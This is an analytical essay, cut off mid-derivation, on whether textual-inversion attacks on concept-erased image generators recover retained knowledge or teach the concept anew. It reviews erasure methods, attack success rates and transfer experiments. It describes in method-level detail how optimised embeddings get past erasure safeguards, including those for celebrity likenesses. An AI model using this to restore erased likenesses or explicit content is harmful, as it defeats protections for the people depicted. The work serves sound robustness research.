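# Do embedding attacks recover erased concepts from image generators or teach them anew?

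## Concept erasure, textual inversion and the disputed inference

Concept erasure edits a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept when a user asks for it. The concept can be an object such as a garbage truck, an artistic style such as Van Gogh's, or the likeness of a particular person. The generator is called the original model before the edit and the erased model after it. Researchers have published many erasure methods since 2023, and attacks on them followed within months. In one common attack, the attacker optimises a new input vector until the erased model draws the concept again, without changing the model's weights. Many researchers read this as proof that the erased model had kept the concept. Whether it is proof depends on how text enters an image generator and on what the attacker optimises.

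Developers took up erasure because the alternatives required heavy computation or were easy to bypass. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, trained version 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and that on 4,703 test prompts the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, against 796 for version 1.4. Filtering the output takes little computation, but anyone with the code can delete the filter. Gandikota and colleagues therefore edited the model's weights, and claimed that this "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

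### From noise to image

Most of the experiments on erasure use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of model. Its autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers (the latent, $z$) and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. The diffusion process runs on latents instead of full-size images, which saves a great deal of computation.

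The generating part is a denoising network, the U-Net. In training, the developers take the latent of a captioned image and mix in random noise $\epsilon$. A randomly drawn time step $t$ sets the amount: a small $t$ leaves the picture nearly intact, and the largest leaves practically nothing of it. The network receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the time step and an encoding $c$ of the caption, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, noise and time steps:

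$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's prediction. To make a new image, the sampler starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent and the sampler removes part of it. After the last step, often the fiftieth, the decoder converts the final latent into a picture.

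### How text steers the image

In *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how Stable Diffusion processes a prompt before it reaches the U-Net. A tokenizer splits the prompt into words and word pieces, and a fixed table gives each piece a vector called a token embedding. A transformer network, the main body of the text encoder, then turns the sequence of token embeddings into the text embedding $c$. The text embedding reflects the whole prompt, whereas a token embedding represents one word piece regardless of its neighbours. Several erasure methods work on the text embedding, while the attack works on a token embedding.

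The text embedding enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each location in the developing image yields a query vector. Two weight matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn the text embedding into keys $K=W_kc$ and values $V=W_vc$, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The closer a location's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value flows into that location. In this way the word "church" comes to affect the part of the picture where the church will stand. The mechanism has lasted: *Empty SPACE* (2026) calls cross-attention a fundamental building block of many state-of-the-art text-to-image models.

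Text also acts through the sampler. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a diffusion model with the condition blanked out at random, so that one network can predict noise both with a prompt and without. At every sampling step they combine the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

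The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. A guidance scale $s$ above 1 amplifies this difference, so the images match the prompt more closely but vary less.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses the same bracket with the sign reversed. They start from the distribution they would like the erased model to have. With $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the new ones,

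$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

An image $x$ becomes less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets how harsh the penalty is. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c\mid x)$ with a ratio of $P(x\mid c)$ to $P(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to scale, an estimate of the gradient of a log probability, so taking gradients turns the wish into a training target:

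$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one adjustable. The adjustable copy produces a half-denoised latent from the concept's name. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the name and without it, and the formula combines the two predictions. Each update moves the adjustable copy's prediction, given the name, towards this combined prediction. Erasure takes a thousand updates and needs no training images. *CRCE* (2025) calls this self-distillation, since the original model supplies the whole training signal.

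With $\eta=1$, the target is the original prediction reflected about the prediction for an empty prompt. If the erased model matches this target exactly and its empty-prompt prediction has not changed, the difference between the two predictions, which guidance multiplies by $s$, has its sign reversed. A prompt for Van Gogh then pushes the sampler away from Van Gogh about as strongly as it pushed the sampler toward Van Gogh before erasure.

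The adjustable weights appear in the loss only together with $c$, the text embedding of a short string such as "Van Gogh". A network that reversed its prediction for this one embedding and otherwise behaved exactly like the original model would therefore minimize the loss. Because the loss depends on the concept's name, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* that ESD suppresses the concept only when the prompt contains that name. They found embeddings far from "Van Gogh" that still made an ESD model produce his style.

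Although the training target mentions only the concept's name, the edit also affects other prompts, because all prompts share the same weights. How far it spreads depends on which layers one trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artistic styles because it mostly preserves other artists' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers. When they used it on Van Gogh, it also removed parts of his style from images in other painters' styles, and they reserve it for objects and nudity. On ten object classes, ESD-u cut the share of images that a classifier assigned to the erased class from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on average, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. French horns almost disappeared (99.6 to 0.4 percent), while churches mostly survived (73.8 to 54.2 percent), and in some of the pictures ESD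 had removed the crosses but left the building. One therefore cannot tell from the training objective how much of the concept remains.

### Other erasure methods

Seven more methods recur in the experiments.

- Unified Concept Editing (UCE): Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, recompute $W_k$ and $W_v$ with a single formula, so that the text embedding of an artist's name yields the keys and values of a neutral word such as "art".
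- Forget-Me-Not: Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, fine-tune the U-Net to minimise the attention it gives to the concept's tokens.
- Selective Amnesia: Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, retrain the concept's prompt on substitute images, while penalising changes to important weights and replaying samples of other concepts.
- RECE: Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, apply UCE, calculate the text embedding that would bring the concept back, erase that as well, and repeat.
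- Task vectors: Pham and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model to draw the concept, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model.
- Gradient ascent: the developer trains in reverse, directly lowering the likelihood of the concept, as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe it.
- STEREO: a first stage searches for adversarial prompts that revive the concept, and a second fine-tunes the model against them.

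UCE, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia, like ESD, start from the concept's name or its tokens. Subtracting a task vector instead changes the weights without reference to any prompt, so Pham and colleagues expected it to hold up better against unfamiliar inputs.

UCE deserves a second look, because its construction says more about what survives than any attack could. It alters two matrices in each cross-attention layer and leaves the rest of the U-Net exactly as it was. If some vector makes the new matrices put out the old keys and values, everything downstream receives what it received in the original model and will draw what the original model drew. The calculation inside RECE looks for such a vector. It chooses the $c'$ that minimises

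$$\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2$$

over all the key and value matrices. Gong and colleagues read the solution as the actual representation of the concept within the edited model. That seems fair for UCE, though the formula also needs $W^{\text{old}}$, so part of what determines $c'$ comes from the original model and not from the edited one. ESD-u offers no comparable shortcut, since it rewrites the layers downstream. The case also has some current interest: *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, because its formula carries over to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

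### Textual inversion

The attack uses textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) developed in *An Image is Worth One Word* to let users put their own cat or favourite toy into generated pictures. Textual inversion finds a new token embedding that makes a frozen model reproduce a few example images.

1. The user collects example images, typically three to five, and adds a placeholder word $S_*$ to the vocabulary. Its token embedding $v$ begins as a copy of the embedding of some rough description, such as "cat".
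2. The program picks one of the images, encodes it as a latent, and adds noise for a random time step.
3. It places $S_*$ in a neutral sentence ("A photo of $S_*$") and runs the sentence through the text encoder.
4. The U-Net predicts the noise from the noisy latent and the encoded sentence, and the program measures the squared error.
5. The program traces the error back through the U-Net and the text encoder to find out how a small change in $v$ would reduce it. It makes that change to $v$ and to nothing else, then returns to step 2. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 such steps.

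Writing $c(v)$ for the text embedding of a sentence that contains the new word, the result is

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the same loss that the developers used to train the generator. They adjusted $\theta$ using hundreds of millions of captioned images, whereas textual inversion keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $v$ using a handful. Textual inversion is thus an ordinary training run in which a single vector holds all the trainable parameters. Gal and colleagues chose a reconstruction loss because they expected it to make that vector encode fine visual detail.

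Concept inversion is textual inversion run on an erased model to bring the erased concept back. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) named the attack in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They took examples from an image search, six for a style and thirty for an object, and optimised the embedding for 1,000 steps. The attacker then writes "A painting in the style of $S_*$", with $S_*$ replacing the painter's name, which the erased model would have ignored. For objects, they generated 500 images per class and used a classifier to measure the share that showed the erased object. This share, the attack success rate, averaged 57.94 percent across seven erasure methods, compared with 9.89 percent when they asked for the object by name.

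### The inference and its gap

From results like these Pham and colleagues concluded that the erased concepts "still persist, albeit remapped to new embeddings". Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Textual inversion on the erased model yields a token embedding that makes the model draw the erased concept.
2. The procedure changed none of the model's weights.
3. Therefore the concept was still in the weights.

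The conclusion is that the erased model has residual knowledge, meaning information about the concept that remains in its weights because the original model trained on it. Lu and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they use textual inversion to probe for traces of knowledge. The reasoning is intuitively compelling because it holds for ordinary words. If a model paints swirling skies when prompted with "Van Gogh", whatever information it has about his style must be in its weights, because the letters of his name don't describe that style and the starting noise is random.

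Unlike a word, an optimised embedding is made from pictures of the concept. The attacker adjusts the vector step by step until it helps the model reproduce them, so information about the concept could pass from the example images through the vector into the output. Premise 2 rules out that the attack wrote anything into the weights, but not that it wrote something into the input. The conclusion needs a further premise, roughly that the vector only points to content the weights already hold, and neither the attack's success nor the frozen weights establish that. Gal and colleagues described textual inversion, their own procedure, as in essence "injecting" the concept into the vocabulary, and Pham and colleagues use the same word when they explain it.

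Pham and colleagues note that an attacker could trivially undo an erasure by fine-tuning the model on enough example images, so they forbid the attacker to modify the weights. Fine-tuning would not show that the model had kept the concept, since the images would have put it back. Textual inversion minimises the same loss on the same sort of images, but adjusts only one vector instead of the whole network. This leaves far less room to teach the concept anew, which may well be enough to rescue the inference that the model had kept it. But the inference then depends on how little information a vector can carry, and that quantitative claim needs its own evidence.

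For some methods the gap in the inference doesn't matter, because the conclusion is true for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues used the inference as early as March 2023 against token blacklisting, which deletes a word's entry from the embedding table. They wrote that blacklisting does not make the model forget anything, since inversion can recover the concept. They were right, but the attack isn't needed to show this, because blacklisting never alters the generator. Nor is it needed for two of the seven methods that Pham and colleagues attacked, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steer the sampler away from a concept and leave all the weights unchanged. ESD, Selective Amnesia and task vectors do change the weights, so for those methods the argument depends on the success of the attack.

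A successful attack shows that the erased model can draw the concept when given the right vector, which is enough to refute the claim that users who hold the weights cannot get around the edit. The dispute is about why the model can draw it. The natural check is a negative control, in which the same attack is run on a model known to lack the concept. If a vector fitted to thirty photographs of garbage trucks also worked on a competent generator whose training data contained no garbage trucks, premises 1 and 2 would both hold for that generator, but the conclusion would be false.

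## The view that the attack recovers what the model kept

On the recovery view, the original model learned the concept from its training images, the edit left that knowledge in place but broke its link to the concept's name, and a successful attack optimises a vector that reaches the knowledge by another route. As a general account of erasure methods, the view goes back to Pham and colleagues, and others have since adopted it. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, write that erasure shifts the mapping from text to image and leaves the visual content in place. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, conclude that current methods disrupt the alignment between text and image without fully erasing the concept.

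### What the attack brought back

Pham and colleagues attacked seven erasure methods in 2023. Five of these edit the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and Ablating Concepts, which retrains the model to produce images of a substitute when given the concept's prompt. They tried to bring back styles, objects and people's likenesses. For likenesses, they used 25 example images and 5,000 optimisation steps instead of the usual 1,000.

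The table gives their attack success rates in percent, averaged separately over ten object classes and over two actors, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. For comparison, the original model scores 77.9 on the objects and 90.9 on the actors when a user asks for them by name.

| Method | Edits weights | Objects, by name | Objects, attack | Actors, by name | Actors, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | yes | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
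| UCE | yes | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Ablating Concepts | yes | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | yes | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | yes | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompts | no | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | no | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

For the actors, Pham and colleagues report that the mean over all seven methods rose from 8.15 to 67.13 percent, although the second figure appears to be the mean of only four methods; the mean over all seven is 65.6 percent. For styles, fifty participants compared each generated picture with five real works and rated, on a scale up to 5, how confident they were that the style was the same. The mean rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

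Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which leave the weights unchanged, raise the object average. The attack increases that average from 9.89 to 57.94 percent over all seven methods, and from 3.5 to 50.0 percent without these two. The effect is still large across the remaining five, which train the model in quite different ways, though a few combinations of method and object stayed near zero.

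Some attacked models did better than the original. After the attack, the ESD model drew a recognisable church in 87.4 percent of images, against 79.6 percent for the original model when prompted by name. For garbage trucks, the UCE model reached 89.6 percent against 83.2. The human judges also rated the attacked models' pictures above the original model's. If the attack only undid the edit, we would expect the attacked models to score no higher than the original. A defender of the recovery view can reply that a vector fitted to thirty photographs of churches is a better prompt than the name. That is plausible, but it implies that the photographs do more than locate old knowledge, and how much more is still in dispute.

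### Erasure as input filtering

Pham and colleagues explain these results with a hypothesis they call input filtering, in which the edit blocks a limited set of inputs and leaves the concept itself intact. The edit does this by changing the weights, not by adding a separate filter, so that the concept's name and closely related prompts no longer produce it but other inputs still do.

In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Pham and colleagues put this in terms of probability. Let $x$ be an image of the concept and $y$ an input to the model. The overall probability that the model draws the concept is an average over inputs:

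$$P_\theta(x)=\int P_\theta(x\mid y)\,p(y)\,dy$$

They believe that erasure methods lower $P_\theta(x\mid y)$ only for certain inputs $y$. A robust method would have to lower $P_\theta(x)$ itself, which nobody can compute in practice.

ESD and the other four weight-editing methods all depend on the concept's name, which makes the hypothesis plausible. The edit lowers $P_\theta(x\mid y)$ for prompts that contain the name, and for other prompts only as a side effect. Developers then test the edited model mostly on the same name and similar prompts, so a model that blocked only these would pass. UCE comes closest to a real filter, because it leaves everything downstream of its edited matrices unchanged.

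In their task-vector paper, Pham and colleagues searched for the edges of the region around "Van Gogh" that ESD had blocked. They ran textual inversion while keeping the vector within a chosen range of cosine similarity to the embedding of his name. On the original model, vectors across a wide range of similarities produced his style, and the results faded gradually, and only at great distance. On the ESD model, the edit had blocked a small neighbourhood of the name, but inversion worked about as well as before in most of the remaining space, including far from the name.

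This fits input filtering, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because an optimiser can find a working vector for almost any concept almost anywhere in the embedding space. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* with 4,800 optimised vectors for 40 visual concepts. They kept each vector so close to an unrelated word that the word remained its nearest neighbour, and the vectors performed as well as unconstrained ones. One vector right next to "cat" made Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw a red vase. This doesn't imply that the model had stored the vase near "cat". Likewise, a Van Gogh vector far from "Van Gogh" need not mark where the model kept his style.

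A toy experiment in the task-vector paper avoids this difficulty because it doesn't optimise against example images. Pham and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on handwritten digits, with a prompt vector of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 by fine-tuning the model to draw the other nine digits whenever it received the prompt for 0. Then they tried every point on a regular grid of prompt vectors, with five values per dimension ($5^8=390{,}625$ points), and used a classifier to check the outputs for zeros. Some of these vectors made the erased model draw a 0 with very high probability.

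The grid is fixed before anyone looks at a picture of a zero, so the only information the prompt adds is which point the search picked. That is less than 19 bits, very little to describe a shape with. When Pham and colleagues instead erased the digit by subtracting a task vector, without reference to any prompt, the same search succeeded far less often. Here input filtering seems the right description. But the experiment did not include a model trained without zeros, and a model that can draw a 6 and a 9 can already draw most of a 0. A setup with eight numbers and ten digits is also much simpler than Stable Diffusion.

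In the same paper, Pham and colleagues define safety with a cap on the length or numerical precision of the input, because they suspect that for some models a long enough prompt might always succeed. If that is right, an attack with a long or precise enough input would work whatever the model had kept, and success would be evidence of recovery only if the input stayed below some limit.

### Vectors that also work on the original model

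If the edit only blocked some inputs, the vector the attack finds should also have worked before the edit. Pham and colleagues tested this by giving vectors learned on erased models to the original model, which drew the concept. They show the result as pictures in Van Gogh's style for ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and Safe Latent Diffusion, but give no success rate. They still put a good deal of weight on it. In their conference slides, they ask whether the methods perform erasure or input filtering, and answer that the learned embeddings transfer.

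The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The vector makes the erased model draw the concept.
2. The same vector makes the original model draw it, although nobody edited that model.
3. So the vector was already a route to the concept before the edit, and the edit missed it.

The 2023 paper describes this as "remapping the concept in token space", which doesn't quite fit the evidence. If the edit had moved the concept to a new embedding, that embedding should work on the erased model but not on the original. In the conference version, Pham and colleagues drop the phrase from this argument and make a more careful claim, which is the one worth testing. They write that erasure suppresses the concept for the embeddings of its name, and that other embeddings work both before and after the edit, so "some degree of input filtering" is taking place.

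Step 3 is the weak point. An erased model is a slightly altered copy of the original. In these experiments it has the same text encoder, and its U-Net must retain most of what it learned in training, since it can still draw other things. If a vector taught the erased model something entirely new, such as the look of one particular toy, it would do so by producing a certain response in the text encoder and U-Net. It would probably produce much the same response in the original model, so the toy would transfer too. The test is even easier to pass with Van Gogh, because the original model already knows his style and might need only a rough hint.

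Optimised vectors, by contrast, mostly fail to transfer between unrelated models. Trabucco and colleagues moved vectors among Stable Diffusion 2.1, an object detector and an image classifier. Vectors trained for generation reached at most 59 percent of the performance of vectors trained directly for classification, and at most 28 percent for detection. Part of the loss may come from the linear map used to translate vectors between embedding spaces, and the tasks also differed. Still, the contrast suggests that transfer depends heavily on how alike two models are. If so, a vector optimised on the erased model may work on the original more because the two models are alike than because of where the concept came from.

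A more informative experiment would train the vector on the original model, then give it unchanged to both the erased model and a control model that has the same design and text encoder but was never trained on the concept. Both would receive the same information from the example images, so if only the erased model draws the concept, the difference must come from their weights, and residual knowledge is the natural explanation. One would also have to check that the original model's vectors for familiar concepts work in the control model. Otherwise, the control might fail only because a separate training run gave it different weights.

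### From the original model to the erased one

Weng and colleagues ran half of this experiment. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplane, dog and ship, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that includes adversarial training. Their reference images came from the original model itself, 150 per class, and they trained a separate vector on each image for 1,500 steps. In one condition they trained the vectors on the erased model, as in ordinary concept inversion. In another they trained them on the original model and carried them over. An object detector then determined the attack success rate, in percent:

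| | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked by name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Vector trained on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Vector trained on the original and carried over | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Carried over, with noise added to the reference images | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |

The drop from the second row to the third is a difficulty for the recovery view. If the knowledge were intact behind a narrow filter, one might expect vectors that reached it in the original model to still reach it. But more than half of the success on ESD and UCE depends on optimising the vectors against the erased weights. The carried vectors do 15 to 17 points better than the concept's name on those two methods, and slightly worse than the name on Receler. The averages also hide wide differences between classes. On ESD, carried vectors produced automobiles in 82.7 percent of images but horses in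 only 18.0 percent, which is no better than the word "horse".

Han and colleagues offer an explanation that is compatible with the view. They suggest that when the optimiser works on the original model, it usually ends up near the token embedding of the concept's name, because the model responds most readily there. Erasure targets the same region, so these vectors stop working along with the name, and a vector trained on the erased model has to end up somewhere else. In support, they plotted vectors for Barack Obama's likeness from the original model and four erased models, and the vectors mostly clustered by the model they were trained on.

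The last row of the table tests this explanation, although Weng and colleagues present it only as a stronger attack. They added slight random noise to each reference image before training the vector, again on the original model, so that the vector would drift in meaning. Success rose from 41.2 to 74.0 percent on ESD and from 35.7 to 54.2 percent on UCE. The noise contains no information about dogs or ships, and the vectors were trained without the erased weights. If the vector works by teaching the model, degrading the images it is trained on should not improve it, whereas an improvement would be expected if the noise moves the vector away from the name and out of the blocked region. Of all the transfer results, this one probably favours the recovery view most.

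The evidence for this view is weaker for Receler. The noise made hardly any difference, yet training directly on the erased model raised success to 56.0 percent. The table fits two explanations. Adversarial training may have widened the blocked region, so that only an optimiser with access to the erased weights could find a way round it. Or the method may have removed more of the concept, leaving the optimiser to supply what was missing.

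Results for transfer between two erased models are also mixed. Han and colleagues learned a Van Gogh vector on an Ablating Concepts model, where it succeeded in 44 percent of images. It succeeded in 26 percent on the UCE model, 3 percent on ESD and 1 percent on Forget-Me-Not, although all four models descend from the same original. A shared origin therefore doesn't guarantee transfer when the recipient has also been edited to remove the concept. This leaves open the objection to the earlier test, in which the recipient was the unedited original. Broad concepts transferred better than narrow ones. Vectors for "dog" from the Forget-Me-Not model scored between 82 and 93 percent on all four models, whereas those for the English springer, a breed of spaniel, scored 92 percent on that model and at most 12 percent on the others. A model may well keep more routes to dogs in general than to one breed,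 but it also has more related animals from which to assemble a dog.

Han and colleagues then found vectors that worked on all four erased models without access to any of them. They alternated between searching for a vector that produced the concept in their own copy of the original model and erasing what that vector produced from the copy. For Van Gogh, the resulting vectors succeeded in 34 to 55 percent of images. The copy loses more of the concept with every round, so the later vectors may have had to supply more of it themselves, which would weaken what otherwise looks like strong support for the recovery view. Weng and colleagues' noise test avoids this problem because they left the original model unchanged.

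Weng and colleagues did not test the vectors on a second recipient, a model that had never learned to draw ships and automobiles, so the 74.0 percent has no baseline. One can say that the noise made the vectors better at getting past the edit, but not how many of the ships and automobiles they would have produced in such a model.

### The recovered concept in new scenes

Another argument for the recovery view comes from using the vector in new prompts. A vector that gives access to the concept should combine with other words as the original name does, whereas one that had merely memorised a few pictures should make the erased model reproduce those pictures and little else. Pham and colleagues therefore generated two sets of images for each erasure method, one of the inverted concept alone and one of the concept in different scenes. They scored the first set for reconstruction and the second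 for editability, using CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match. The erased models scored close to the original Stable Diffusion on both, which Pham and colleagues took as a sign that the models can in principle still produce the concepts.

The argument does rule out crude copying. But Gal and colleagues invented textual inversion to place new things in new scenes, and they report that it worked for unique objects, which there was no particular reason to expect in the generator's training data. A vector can therefore pass the editability test even when the particular thing it stands for was new to the model.

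It is less clear how far this extends to erased concepts. The generator can already draw cats in natural poses, at the right size and with realistic light on their fur, so the vector for a user's cat only has to add what distinguishes it from other cats. Erasing "garbage truck" removes a kind of thing, and erasing "Van Gogh" removes a whole manner of painting, so a vector that taught either from nothing would have to supply more. But an erased model can still draw trucks, oil paint and visible brushstrokes, so the starting point may not be so different from the one for the user's cat.

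Gal and colleagues also describe a trade-off that could make the test more precise. Textual-inversion vectors that reproduce the example images more closely tend to be less editable. If the erased model still has the concept, the attack should do no worse on this trade-off than textual inversion of the same concept on the original model. If the vector has to supply the concept itself, it should lose more editability for the same fidelity. The similar scores that Pham and colleagues found therefore give some support to the recovery view, but judging how much would require the same two scores for concepts that neither model had ever learned. Pham and colleagues did run controls with such concepts, but they tested only whether inversion works at all, not editability.

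## The view that the attack teaches the concept anew or rebuilds it from parts

On the teaching view, the optimised vector supplies the concept, so the attack would also work on a competent generator trained without any images of garbage trucks. The main argument for this view is that Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion for concepts new to the model, so success on an erased model may show only that the method works as designed.

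Pham and colleagues raised this objection themselves and ran two controls to answer it. They write that if textual inversion can produce totally novel concepts, even filtering the training data might not keep a model from drawing harmful or copyrighted things. This matters to developers because, if the teaching view is right, no erasure method could pass the test without ruining the generator, and neither could a new model trained from scratch on clean data.

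### What textual inversion adds to a frozen model

Gal and colleagues used an older model related to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters and a different text encoder. To test whether their vectors did more than a good description, they showed crowd workers four pictures of an object and asked for captions from which an artist could recreate it. For each object they collected five captions of up to twelve words and five of up to thirty. Images generated from the captions showed the object's most prominent features but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern of a teapot. A single optimised vector captured these finer features. The vector therefore carried visual detail from the example images that captions of up to thirty words did not, and the teaching view depends on this kind of transfer.

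They also used CLIP to measure how similar the generated pictures were to the examples, with 64 images per concept. The score was about the same as for pictures picked at random from the example set. Their experiments with styles were even closer to the later attack. They gave the model a few pictures by one artist, whose style they described as unknown to it, and trained the vector in the sentence "A painting in the style of $S_*$". Pham and colleagues used practically the same sentence to bring back Van Gogh's style.

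In another experiment, Gal and colleagues used a generator that drew a narrow range of people for the word "doctor". They learned a new vector for doctors from a small, more varied set of pictures, and the doctors it produced were more diverse in perceived gender and ethnicity. The model could already draw doctors, so a vector for a concept the model already has can add information from the example images. Some of what an attack "recovers" may therefore come from the attacker's pictures, even when the concept survived erasure. The experiment doesn't show that a vector could add the concept of a doctor to a model that lacked it.

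Textual inversion was poor at reproducing precise shapes and often captured what Gal and colleagues call the "semantic" essence of an object instead. Their similarity score does not reflect this well, because CLIP is not very sensitive to shape. The model could combine two learned concepts in one picture but failed to place them side by side. Most of the published pictures were the best of sixteen attempts. When Gal and colleagues varied the number of pictures of one sculpture from 1 to 25, about five worked best. Larger sets barely improved the likeness and made the vector harder to use in new scenes.

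These limits do little to defend the recovery view for objects, because a classifier that looks for a garbage truck accepts any garbage truck, so an attack can get the exact shape wrong as long as it captures the essence. They matter more for people's faces. Gal and colleagues considered the risk that someone might use their method to forge pictures of private individuals, but judged that it did not preserve identity well enough to be a concern. Yet when Pham and colleagues attacked models from which Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie had been erased, a celebrity detector recognised the actors in well over half the images. If a vector can't teach a stranger's face but does bring back a famous one, the famous face probably came from the weights. The two experiments used different generators and different numbers of pictures, so I consider this only suggestive, but anyone who holds the teaching view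 has to explain it.

The new objects were also not entirely new to the model. When Gal and colleagues learned a vector for a particular bowl, the model could generate images of food in it because it had already learned how bowls are used. As with the user's cat, the vector only had to specify which bowl, whereas an attack on "garbage truck" has to bring back the whole category.

### Erased models as stand-ins for models that never knew

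In a more direct precedent, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2023) ran almost the same procedure as Pham and colleagues and interpreted it as learning. Their paper, *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models*, describes DA-Fusion, a method for training image classifiers from a handful of labelled photographs by having Stable Diffusion make variations of them. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on thousands of pictures of cats and aeroplanes, and the researchers worried that the classifier might improve because those pictures were leaking into its training set. The method might then fail on anything the generator had not been trained on.

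To rule this out, they erased each class from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, which took two hours of computing per class, and treated the erased model as not knowing the class. They then ran textual inversion on it for 1,000 steps, the same number that Pham and colleagues used for objects. They started the vector from the embedding of "the" so that the starting word carried no information about the class. They used the learned vector to generate ten variations of each real photograph, then trained the classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic pictures.

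On two standard collections of everyday objects, accuracy was up to five percentage points higher than with ordinary augmentation, which only flips and rotates the photographs. Trabucco and colleagues concluded that the method generalises to concepts that Stable Diffusion wasn't trained on. They had separate evidence for this from leafy spurge, an invasive weed they photographed from the air, but for cats and aeroplanes the conclusion depends entirely on the erasure having worked. They describe the edit inconsistently, saying in one place that it removes knowledge of the class and in another that it hides it.

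Two features of the design weaken the result as evidence for teaching. The program started each variation from a real photograph with added noise, rather than from pure noise, and let the model finish the picture, so much of the object could come straight from the photograph. The measure was also the accuracy of a classifier trained on the pictures, which can improve even if nobody would recognise the object in them.

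Trabucco and colleagues compared DA-Fusion with Real Guidance, a method that also started from real photographs but used the class name in place of a learned vector. On the erased models, Real Guidance did no better than flips and rotations, which suggests that the vector contributed something. But the comparison puts Real Guidance at a disadvantage, because ESD trains the model to steer away from the concept when the prompt contains its name. A prompt such as "a photo" would have been fairer. DA-Fusion also varied the amount of noise from picture to picture, while Real Guidance kept it fixed. In a separate test, this variation alone accounted for part of DA-Fusion's advantage.

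Trabucco and colleagues also ran the method without erasing anything, only keeping the class name out of the prompt, and accuracy rose more, by as much as ten points. If the vector supplied the whole concept, it should have made little difference whether the weights still held it. They therefore credit part of the larger gain to the model's prior knowledge. Erasure made something unavailable that textual inversion did not restore, which is a problem for the view that the concept sits intact behind a filter. The result is also a problem for the view that the attack only teaches the concept anew, unless the edit made the generator worse in general. The experiment doesn't establish whether the gain that remained after erasure, which is the disputed part, came from the photographs, the vector or residual knowledge.

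### Why both readings need a control

The disagreement between the two groups is easier to see in terms of probability. Let $S$ be the event that the attack succeeds and $K$ the hypothesis that the erased model kept the concept. Then

$$\frac{P(K\mid S)}{P(\neg K\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid K)}{P(S\mid \neg K)}\times\frac{P(K)}{P(\neg K)}$$

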